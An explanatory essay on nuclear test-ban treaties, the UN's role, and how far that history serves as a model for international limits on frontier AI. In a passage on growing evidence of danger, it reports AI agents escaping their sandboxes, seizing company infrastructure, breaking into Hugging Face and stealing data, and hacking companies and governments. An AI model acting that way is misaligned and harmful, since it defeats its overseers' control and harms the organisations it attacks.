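# Nuclear Test-Ban Treaties and the United Nations as a Model for Governing AI

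## The test-ban treaties, the United Nations and frontier AI: the background

A nuclear test-ban treaty is an agreement between states to limit or stop nuclear explosions. The main ones date from 1963, 1974 and 1996. Diplomats negotiated them partly inside the United Nations and partly outside it. The 1996 treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion everywhere, has still not become binding law. Even so, testing has nearly stopped. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades.

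Many people now want governments to agree to international limits on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They often cite nuclear arms control as the precedent. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of physics and law, and a little of computer science.

### Nuclear tests

In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split uranium or plutonium atoms, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. When this process keeps itself going, it is called a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, explained in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five officially recognized nuclear powers take the 1996 test-ban treaty to cover any test that produces such a reaction. Laboratory experiments that stop short of one are still allowed.

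The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen, can yield much more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) gives 15 megatons for Castle Bravo, the largest American test, which is roughly a thousand times the Hiroshima yield. The Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 yielded about 50 megatons.

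Fallout is the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later comes down, sometimes very far away. Castle Bravo, a U.S. test at Bikini atoll in March 1954, made it a political issue. The device's designers expected about 8 megatons and got nearly twice that, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The debris sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. An underground explosion releases very little fallout if the rock contains it, though some tests have leaked.

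Governments test nuclear weapons mostly to find out whether a new warhead design works and to measure what an explosion does to ships, equipment and buildings. They have also tested to show others what weapons they have. How much a weapons program depends on testing is less clear than advocates of a ban sometimes suggest. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* describes the 1996 treaty as making it almost impossible for a newcomer to develop nuclear weapons, but the same page lists South Africa, which built a small arsenal with no publicly known test, and Israel, which has never openly tested. The United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima. Hydrogen bombs and compact modern warheads are much harder to get right without a test, so a ban probably does more to stop countries improving their arsenals than to stop them building a first, crude bomb.

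### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, unlike a national law, which binds everyone on a country's territory whether or not they consent. Police and courts enforce national laws, but no world police force enforces treaties. Treaties usually don't bind companies or private people directly, so a state that joins one has to control them through its own laws.

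Negotiations on the 1963 treaty began in a UN subcommittee in May 1955 and dragged on for eight years. American, British and Soviet delegates then met in Moscow on July 15, 1963 and finished the text within ten days. Their foreign ministers signed it on August 5. A government that signs a treaty signals that it accepts the text and intends to join. It must not undercut the treaty in the meantime, but for an agreement like this one, it is not yet bound by the terms.

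Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty. Each country has its own procedure. In the United States, two-thirds of the voting senators must first consent. They did so on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, and President Kennedy ratified the treaty on October 7. A treaty enters into force, or becomes binding law, once the conditions written into it are met. This treaty required ratification by the three original parties, and all three had deposited their papers by October 10.

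A treaty can take much longer to enter into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second treaty, a cap on underground tests, in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. In 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the limit while ratification was pending, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

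States can also declare a moratorium, a halt that no treaty requires and that the declaring party can end at will. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing from November 1958 until September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed, two days after saying that it would. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

### What the UN organs can and cannot do

All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate any subject, commission studies, set up negotiating bodies and adopt the text of a treaty. It cannot make a state join a treaty, because its resolutions to governments are recommendations. On September 10, 1996, it adopted the comprehensive test ban treaty and asked the Secretary-General to open it for signature (*History of the Treaty*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs), but the vote did not require any state to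 stop testing.

The Security Council, unlike the Assembly, can make decisions that every UN member must carry out, including sanctions, and can authorize force against a threat to peace. A decision needs the votes of nine of its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it by voting no, except on procedural matters. The Council has condemned and sanctioned North Korea over its nuclear tests. It could not do the same to a permanent member unless that member chose not to use its veto, and the five permanent members are also the five officially recognized nuclear powers.

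The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, drafts arms treaties. It reports to the General Assembly but is formally separate from the UN. The Assembly recognized it in 1978 as the single multilateral forum for disarmament negotiations, and UNODA credits the Conference and its predecessors with the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The Conference works by consensus, so one state can block a text. The test-ban talks there ended without unanimity on August 9, 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war. Supporters had to take the draft to the Assembly. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

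There is still a case for consensus, because rivals find it harder to disown a rule they have all accepted. Ebo (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, treats this as a balance between making progress and keeping the legitimacy of unanimous outcomes.

### The agreements and the inspectors

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing state's borders. More than 120 states have joined the three original parties, but France and China never signed. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

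The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, a bilateral agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association lists seismic monitoring, direct measurement of yield and on-site inspection among the treaty's verification measures.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. By 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. The treaty enters into force only when all 44 countries listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia.

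The CTBTO, based in Vienna, runs the CTBT's monitoring. It legally remains a Preparatory Commission until the treaty takes effect. Its main instrument is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned worldwide network of 337 facilities, most of them already running. The IMS is one form of verification, the process by which parties find out whether the others are keeping an agreement. States also rely on national technical means, which are their own satellites and seismic stations that monitor other states from outside their territory, and on on-site inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious place on another state's territory.

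The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested them before 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and also based in Vienna, inspects civilian nuclear material and facilities to check that nobody diverts the material to bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. The agency does not monitor compliance with the test bans.

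### The record of testing, 1945 to 2026

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests, 528 of them in the atmosphere and 1,528 underground. The United States (1,030) and the Soviet Union (715) conducted about 85 percent of them. Other lists differ slightly. The US Department of Energy now counts 1,054 American tests because it includes 24 conducted jointly with Britain. By convention, explosions set off together count as one test, so Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions on May 28, 1998 add one to the total.

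The tally counts only confirmed tests. It therefore leaves out a suspected nuclear explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979, which many independent experts attribute to Israel and South Africa, and a very small test that the United States accuses China of conducting in 2020, on which the monitoring data are inconclusive.

| Year | Event | Tests worldwide that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico; the UN comes into being | 1 |
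| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 1 |
| 1954 | Castle Bravo spreads fallout across the Pacific; India's prime minister Nehru calls for a halt to testing | 16 |
| 1957 | The IAEA begins work | 55 |
| 1958 | The three nuclear powers begin a moratorium in November | 116 |
| 1961 | The Soviet Union ends the moratorium and explodes the Tsar Bomba | 71 |
| 1962 | Testing peaks | 178 |
| 1963 | The PTBT enters into force | 50 |
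| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 79 |
| 1974 | Washington and Moscow sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty; India tests for the first time | 55 |
| 1990 | The Soviet Union conducts its last test; the Threshold Test Ban Treaty enters into force | 18 |
| 1992 | The United States conducts its last test | 8 |
| 1996 | France and China conduct their last tests; the General Assembly adopts the CTBT | 3 |
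| 1998 | India and Pakistan test | 4 |
| 2017 | North Korea conducts its sixth test, the latest by any country | 1 |
| 2023 | Russia revokes its ratification of the CTBT | 0 |
| 2025 | The United States and Russia threaten to resume testing | 0 |
| 2026 | The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expires | 0 so far |

The treaties do not account for all of the decline in nuclear testing. The PTBT moved most testing underground but did not reduce it. The number of tests rose from 50 in 1963 to 60 in 1964 and 76 in 1966. The big drop came as the Cold War ended, from 28 tests in 1989 to one in 1993. Formal negotiations on the CTBT had not yet started, so that treaty cannot have caused the fall, but it may well have helped to make it last. Since it opened for signature in September 1996, there have been ten known tests: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. None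 of these countries has signed it.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the General Assembly that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In January 2026, the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) reported that more than eight years had passed since North Korea's last test, on September 3, 2017. The previous longest period without a test ran from May 1998 to October 2006.

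It is uncertain whether the pause in nuclear testing will last. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis." A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed in February 2026, as Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

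The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no date or arms control talks. Trump said he and Xi also agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Frontier AI

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, sometimes more. Developers give it data, mostly text at first, and have it predict what comes next, rather than programming its abilities by hand. A program then measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. This long computation, which produces the model, is called a training run.

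Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outsiders estimate that training it took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A high-end AI chip of that period could perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so ten thousand of them would have needed about two months. Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

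Training compute can be measured, so rule-makers can set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, somewhat as the 1974 treaty bans nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Some proposed treaties go further than thresholds and would ban the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all tasks.

Negotiators took 41 years, from 1955 to 1996, to get from the first test-ban talks to a comprehensive treaty text, which is still not in force thirty years later. Nuclear tests shake the ground and can leave radioactive dust in other countries, whereas training an AI model does neither. What can designers of an AI agreement learn from this record?

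## What the nuclear comparison can and cannot be used for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed an AI agency modeled on it. Much of the debate since then has been about whether to copy the IAEA. But people drafting an AI agreement can take other things from nuclear history, such as a way of thinking or a list of mistakes, and even a decisive objection to an "IAEA for AI" may not apply to those.

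### What researchers borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works to map what scholars take from the nuclear case. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA." Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations. Hatz excluded works that only propose applying existing law to AI weapons.

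These rules probably bias the sample of 43 works toward those by people who already find the comparison useful, because someone who rejects it outright has little reason to write a nuclear case study. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether they are right to use it.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the first attempts by scientists and officials to control nuclear technology in the 1940s, strategy between rival powers, international agencies and treaties, and safety rules inside a country. The works on domestic safety rules are mostly recent and cover questions such as whether AI developers should have to prove in advance that their risks are below a set level, as nuclear regulators demand. The arms control treaties that Hatz names cover missiles, strategic arsenals, and chemical and biological weapons. The omission of the test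 bans is unfortunate because they restrain countries that already have the technology, while the IAEA mostly watches those that don't.

Across the four areas, Hatz found three uses for the analogy that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. One is to provide a vocabulary for strategy. Cold War theorists worked out in detail what deterrence and stability mean, and AI researchers can adapt their ideas. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of nuclear rivalry with a model of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

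In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), McNamara (2024) borrows another Cold War idea, "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction." One power takes a voluntary step toward restraint and presses its rivals to match it. McNamara suggests that the European Union might go first. But the EU is well behind the United States and China in AI, so its restraint would give them little reason to respond.

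Nuclear vocabulary can also mislead. Most scholars in Hatz's review reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, though they accept it for military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends its nuclear focus partly by arguing that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions are a good reason to explain things in nuclear terms, but they don't show that a nuclear inspection scheme would work on data centers.

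The analogy is also useful for identifying what fails. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, despite its extreme security. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to keep rivals behind while they put off safety work until just before they build something dangerous. Such a lesson carries over well if the cause of the failure exists in both cases, and AI companies are also targets for spies.

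Finally, nuclear history widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. In 1946 the United States formally proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. This would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. The proposal shows that governments will consider radical ideas when they are frightened enough, but the plan failed, so it isn't evidence that such ideas work.

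### Likenesses and differences

Nuclear weapons and AI both have civilian and military uses, both could cause a catastrophe, and both arrived during a contest between great powers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also point out that in the 1940s, as now, the science was moving quickly and nobody knew what it would lead to.

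Their list of differences is longer. AI accidents are probably harder to prevent, because a bomb or a reactor does not adapt to its surroundings. More nuclear weapons add little security once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A few differences favor an AI agreement. The Americans and Soviets of the 1940s knew less about each other than today's great powers do, and their economic systems were incompatible. But they had also just fought a catastrophic war as allies.

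### An early rejection, and what has changed

A month after Altman's testimony, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They said nuclear weapons posed a known and measurable threat to human survival, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable threat from AI. They also thought talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. They expected IAEA-style safeguards to fail because inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, but software leaves no such trace.

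Evidence of the danger has grown since then. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article on slowing the AI race, describes an incident in the spring of 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them. They took over part of the company's infrastructure, then broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, and stole private information. No human had prompted them. According to Trager, other developers, among them Anthropic, Google and Tencent, have found their own agents hacking companies and even governments. Developers have therefore already lost control of some AI systems, though the harm described here is far short of extinction.

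In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building rather than arms control because they set no limits and include no verification.

The nuclear model looks less successful than it did when Afina and Lewis called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful and counted Iran, so far, among the successes. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and to bargain its program away have since failed to settle the matter, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty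 ended without an agreed document. Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild the superpower-era treaty system now that there are three leading nuclear powers instead of two. Anyone who proposes copying that system for AI has to explain why it would work better there.

### The main objections and the best replies

**AI is general-purpose.** Countries want nuclear technology mainly for electricity and bombs, while AI has uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes this its first objection. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material, but the AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

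Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to settle that by negotiation, not physics. Another answer is to prohibit an event instead of a purpose, as the test bans do. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions whatever they are for, so nobody has to judge a government's intentions. A treaty could treat training runs above a certain size the same way. But the world would give up far more, because nuclear explosions have very little value, while large training runs produce models that millions of people want. So the objection is about scope. It's possible to define a broad ban on AI development, but the broader the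 ban, the more benefits it sacrifices.

**AI models are software and can be copied.** Once a developer releases a model for download, nobody can recall it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced ones into China.

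Copying is a serious problem for any plan to keep AI out of other countries' hands. It is less serious for an agreement modeled on a test ban, which would limit what the leading developers do. Copying comes after training, and a frontier training run still needs a great many chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. But copying does affect how quickly violations must be detected. If seismologists identify a nuclear test a day later, the other parties can still respond, and the explosion hasn't given anyone else a bomb. A day after a forbidden training run ends, however, copies of the model may be anywhere, so monitoring has to work while the run is in progress.

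**Private companies lead AI development.** Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies around the world produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. McNamara worries that AI experts are also less independent than nuclear scientists were. Many leading AI researchers work for firms that profit from moving quickly, whereas nuclear scientists on government programs had no share price to consider.

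A treaty can still govern companies through the states that host them. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero propose the same for AI. But company interests can weaken such a treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information. The fact that companies lead AI development matters less to the question of which countries must join, because those companies are concentrated in a few places. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced models. An agreement needs those two governments, and the other countries that make or host the chips, much more than it needs every country with an AI start-up.

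**AI changes too fast for rules made at the pace of nuclear treaties.** Governments founded the IAEA more than a decade after the Second World War ended, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first atomic bombs. AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule written for this year's models may be useless by the time enough countries have ratified it.

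Klyman and Piliero propose regulating behavior. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies accepted limits on their conduct, such as how close their ships could come to one another. These limits applied whatever equipment the ships carried, so new equipment didn't make them obsolete. That approach works for duties such as reporting an accident or announcing a large training run, but it won't keep a compute threshold up to date. For that, the parties need a forum that can revise technical limits without another round of ratification. The Conference on Disarmament would be a poor choice because any member can block a decision. Trager points out that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

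After Hiroshima, everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city. AI has produced no comparable event, and governments still disagree about how dangerous it is. Several authors in Hatz's review regard this as a basic reason why nuclear-style institutions won't transfer to AI.

Röhrlich considers the story behind this objection too simple. Hiroshima did not persuade world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several of the people who built the early nuclear order thought they couldn't stop it. In the short run, the bombing instead led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. The fallout from the Castle Bravo test, rather than Hiroshima, prompted the test bans, and the first treaty still took nine more years.

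A disaster, then, is not enough to produce an agreement. It is harder to say whether governments can agree without one, because every nuclear treaty came after Hiroshima. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative whose organizers want governments and AI companies to act before today's choices become constraints, but the nuclear record contains no such success to copy. States that don't feel the danger will need another reason to join. Wasil and colleagues found that nuclear and chemical agreements offered one by helping members use the technologies peacefully.

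### Methods carry over better than motives

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic."

The methodological part consists of tools for working out what outsiders can observe under an agreement, how much access inspectors need, what secrets they will learn in the process, and how much doubt each side can accept. Arms control scholars have studied these questions for decades, and their work helps even if inspectors are counting chips instead of warheads. For example, people working on AI agreements can learn from seismologists how to argue about detection limits, even if training runs don't resemble earthquakes.

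A strategic analogy would make the further claim that rivals in AI have the same reasons for restraint as nuclear rivals had. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. In AI, a country might expect a lead to become permanent, which would give it much less to gain from a deal. Daley assumes for the sake of argument that both sides want some limited monitoring, and says explicitly that verification can't create that wish where it doesn't exist. Someone can therefore accept nearly all the lessons of nuclear history about inspections and still think that Washington and Beijing will never sign an agreement.

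### Reasoning from one history

All of these lessons come from a single run of events. Zaidi and Dafoe call this the "n=1" problem. One big shock, such as a different leader or a war, might have changed the result, and nobody can test whether it would have. They add that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The several test-ban treaties are not independent cases, because the same few governments negotiated them during and just after the same rivalry.

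Zaidi and Dafoe's remedy is to focus less on the outcome and more on the steps that led to it: how leaders reacted to new information, what they came to believe, and why they chose as they did. For the test bans, this means being cautious about large claims, such as that the treaties prevented a nuclear war. Smaller claims are safer because they don't require a second Cold War for comparison. One example is that the CTBT's own ratification rule has kept it from entering into force.

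### Other precedents

Another way around the problem is to look at more than one technology, and AI has no shortage of alternatives.

- **Chemical weapons:** an agency with 193 member states runs both routine inspections and investigations of suspected violations, which suggests giving AI inspectors a right to follow up allegations.
- **Biological weapons:** a ban with no inspectorate failed to catch a secret Soviet program until defectors exposed it, which suggests that an AI treaty should not rely on states to report on themselves.
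- **Climate science:** the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research for governments, which suggests, as Afina and Lewis propose, settling the evidence on AI risk internationally before writing rules.
- **Aviation:** the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and checks whether governments enforce them, which suggests auditing national AI regulators and leaving the companies to them.
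- **Finance:** the Financial Action Task Force blacklists countries with weak controls and banks then avoid them, which suggests cutting off chips and AI services to countries that don't meet a safety standard.

Trager favors the last two, arguing that a standards body could start within months and would not need foreign inspectors inside AI companies. Aviation and finance also inspired proposals for the United States alone. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* says that in mid-2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for mandatory testing of powerful AI systems, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

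These rivals are partly connected to the nuclear case. The chemical weapons agency, for example, was modelled on the IAEA. The right choice may also depend on which AI systems a treaty is meant to cover. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of four technologies, Vermeer (2024) concluded that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well at present. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer looks to the rules on genetic engineering. The nuclear precedent will therefore fit much less well if training a dangerous model becomes cheap.

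## Deciding whether national laws are enough or a treaty is needed

A government that worries about an AI model in its own country can pass a law, which is usually quicker than negotiating a treaty and easier to enforce. People who want a treaty therefore have to explain what national laws can't do. They usually point to two problems that nuclear testing also raised: some of the danger comes from countries where the law doesn't apply, and a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

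### Harm from other countries' tests

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 spread over about 11,000 square kilometers of the Pacific. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, conclude that radiation contributed to the death of a crew member of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat. Japan had no say in the test, and no Japanese law could have prevented it. Debris from a Soviet test fell over Japan the same year.

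Fallout also reached people who lived nowhere near a test site. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones. Its half-life is about 29 years. American researchers who collected children's milk teeth found strontium-90 building up in them, and Soviet scientists found about as much of it in western Russia as in the eastern United States.

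The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that built and tested the warheads, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies raised doubts about this. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

A public campaign formed around these findings. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures against testing from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 Soviet scientists. American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957. President Eisenhower already felt the pressure in May 1954, when he told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," and argued that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot.

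The campaign and the treaty of 1963 both dealt mostly with fallout. The treaty was a public health success, although some of the underground tests it permitted leaked radioactive gas across borders, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington.

The PTBT also did not bind France and China, which did not join. After 1963, France carried out more than 40 atmospheric tests over the South Pacific, and China carried out more than 20 atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court ruled in 1974 that these public statements were legally binding. So a national declaration, made under pressure from neighbors, ended France's atmospheric testing, which the treaty had not done.

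### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick. But scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that monitoring a ban was feasible. On August 22 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when negotiations opened on October 31. All three nuclear powers hurried to test before the deadline. The United States carried out at least 54 explosions in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out 14.

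No country signed an agreement to halt testing. From the start of 1960 the United States considered itself free to resume, and the Soviet Union promised to refrain only as long as the West did. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb that February. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which wrecked a summit where the leaders had hoped to settle the remaining disputes. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

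In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said that the Soviets had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after secretly preparing for many more. Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision to resume American atmospheric tests, so his account is not neutral. But a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had supported a ban, also concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the moratorium. American weapons laboratories had been much less active.

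There is no evidence that the Soviets tested secretly during the moratorium, and another panel that looked into this in 1961 found none. The trouble was that the Soviets prepared to resume testing and the United States didn't. Kennedy said that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place, and promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

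Kennedy did use short pauses in testing. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks, but said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that he would not accept another indefinite halt. In June he stopped atmospheric tests and announced the Moscow talks in the same speech, and the three powers signed the PTBT eight weeks later. The treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw, whereas the Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed testing in 1961.

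### Thirty years without a treaty in force

The moratoria of the 1990s are the best evidence that governments can stop nuclear testing without a binding treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by the end of 1992, and Congress made the American halt law. The law banned all tests for nine months, allowed a few until September 1996, and after that banned them unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the United States never carried out the tests the law allowed. The legal ban lapsed when India tested in 1998, but the United States still did not test.

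IPPNW dates a common moratorium of the United States, Russia, France and Britain to 1992, but France broke it with six tests in 1995 and 1996. China carried out seven between 1993 and July 1996. Both governments said they needed data from some final tests before they could stop for good. So before the CTBT was ready, moratoria held in three of the five nuclear powers. Since it opened for signature, they have held in all five, apart from disputed accusations of very small tests.

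Skeptics of treaties can fairly point out that the CTBT has never been in force during those thirty years. Defenders can reply that all five powers signed it and so must not undercut it, and that its monitoring stations have run for most of that time. The history doesn't let us separate these effects.

The United States and Russia also had much less to lose by stopping than in 1958. The Cold War was over, and they had data from more than 1,700 tests, along with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. A country with that much data also has a selfish reason not to resume testing. If the United States resumed, China, which has conducted only 45 tests, would probably follow and learn more than the United States would. But a leader can quickly end such restraint, as the American and Russian threats of 2025 and 2026 to resume testing show.

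### When holding back makes sense

A small example helps explain why one moratorium collapsed and the other lasted. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers stand for how well each state does. They are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| What the states do | If racing pays | If racing endangers the racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
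| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

Suppose each country gains an advantage by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A national law against racing makes the country that passes it worse off. If A bans racing, B still races, and A gets 1 instead of 2.

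Now suppose that A and B agree to hold back and let inspectors check. If A cheats, the inspectors catch it with probability *p*. When they do, the agreement ends, both states race and A gets 2. When they don't, A gets 4. On average, cheating pays

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*.

Holding back yields 3, so it is the better choice only if the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than one half. Cheating yields 3.5 if that chance is 25 percent and 2.5 if it is 75 percent.

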